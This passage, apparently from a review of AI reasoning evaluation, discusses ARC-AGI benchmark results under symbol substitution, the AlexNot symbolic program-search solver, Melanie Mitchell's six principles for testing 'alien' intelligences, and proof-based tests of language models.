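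These scores don't show whether the models use the rules the designers intended. To test how much the digits matter, Beger and colleagues replaced each one with a symbol, such as ? for 1 and & for 2, and gave the public puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder to read, as the brackets were in some letter-string prompts. The test resembles the letter-string tests with invented alphabets, and it predates the models that now score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

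ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand. One recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. People wrote this kind of symbolic description for RF4, whereas Astra wrote its own.

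### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

Digits are symbolic input, so a symbolic system might be expected to do well on ARC. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests this with AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot looks for short programs that reproduce the example grids, on the principle that a short program that fits the data has captured its pattern. It improves a population of candidate programs by evolutionary search, guided by hand-coded detectors for core-knowledge patterns.

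AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33 percent), using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a cheap language model at 61.4 percent and $0.04 per puzzle, about 1,100 times the cost. That model was tested on unpublished puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public set used to test AlexNot.

Case and Danger argue that a purely symbolic system can find some new rules at almost no cost and that people can read its reasoning, but they don't argue for a return to such systems. AlexNot combined with a neural solver from the 2025 competition scored 31.53 percent. AlexNot's own result also counts against the idea that writing a puzzle as symbols makes it easy for a machine. It received every cell exactly and still failed 104 of the 120 puzzles, because it had to work out which cells form an object and which relations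 matter.

The stronger systems also search for programs, but a language model proposes them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which several copies of a model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another process revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard.

### Mitchell's six principles

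Drawing on this work, Mitchell argues that researchers should test AI systems as psychologists test babies and animals, whose minds they also can't assume to be like an adult human's. She made this argument in a keynote at NeurIPS in December 2025, in the write-up *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and in a 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*

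| Principle | One of her examples |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own habit of seeing human traits | A monkey that seems to smile is terrified |
| Doubt every hypothesis and test rival explanations | Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic |
| Vary the test items | Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet |
| Look for the mechanism behind a score | Asking models for the rule behind a grid |
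| Separate competence from performance | Models that state the right rule but misread the picture |
| Study errors and publish negative results | GPT-4 errs more when the right answer is an unusual text |

She considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and says that people who evaluate AI largely ignore it. The horse Clever Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and a German commission in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

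Her other example is a 2007 study, which reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another one up a hill to a puppet that pushes it down. A second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed. The first group disputed that experiment, and in 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the study and found no significant preference for the helper.

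By these principles, the ConceptARC study does well on mechanism and competence but less well on rival explanations. The natural control for its main claim about shortcuts would be to give people the grids as digits, to see whether the shortcuts come from the models or from the number code.

### Is a test made only of pictures fair?

Mitchell's principles don't settle whether to present a puzzle as text or as images. One can object that a purely visual puzzle tests a single narrow kind of reasoning and is unfair to language models, which learn mainly from text. The ConceptARC results partly support this objection. An examiner who saw only o3's 29 percent score on pictures would not have known that it found the intended rule 40 percent of the time.

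Digits give the solver the exact colour of every cell, which a person has to perceive, and they add an order among the colours that the designers never intended. But in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are neighbours in the picture and 30 places apart in the text. Each form therefore makes some rules easier to find and others harder, so a solver that did equally well on both would be much more convincing than one that did well on only one.

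Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, test language models on logical proofs instead of grids or drawings. The notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks every step. Like Mitchell, they worry that a right answer can come from bad reasoning. They also find a similar split between competence and performance, since models often plan a proof well but make mistakes in the individual steps. Some models even use a faulty step in their own proof and then reject the same step when they see it alone.

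Such a test is fairer to a language model and much harder to pass by a shortcut. But it measures deduction, in which the solver works out what follows from given premises. The premises are already written in symbols, so the solver never has to decide how to describe what it sees, and that decision is most of the work in a Bongard problem.
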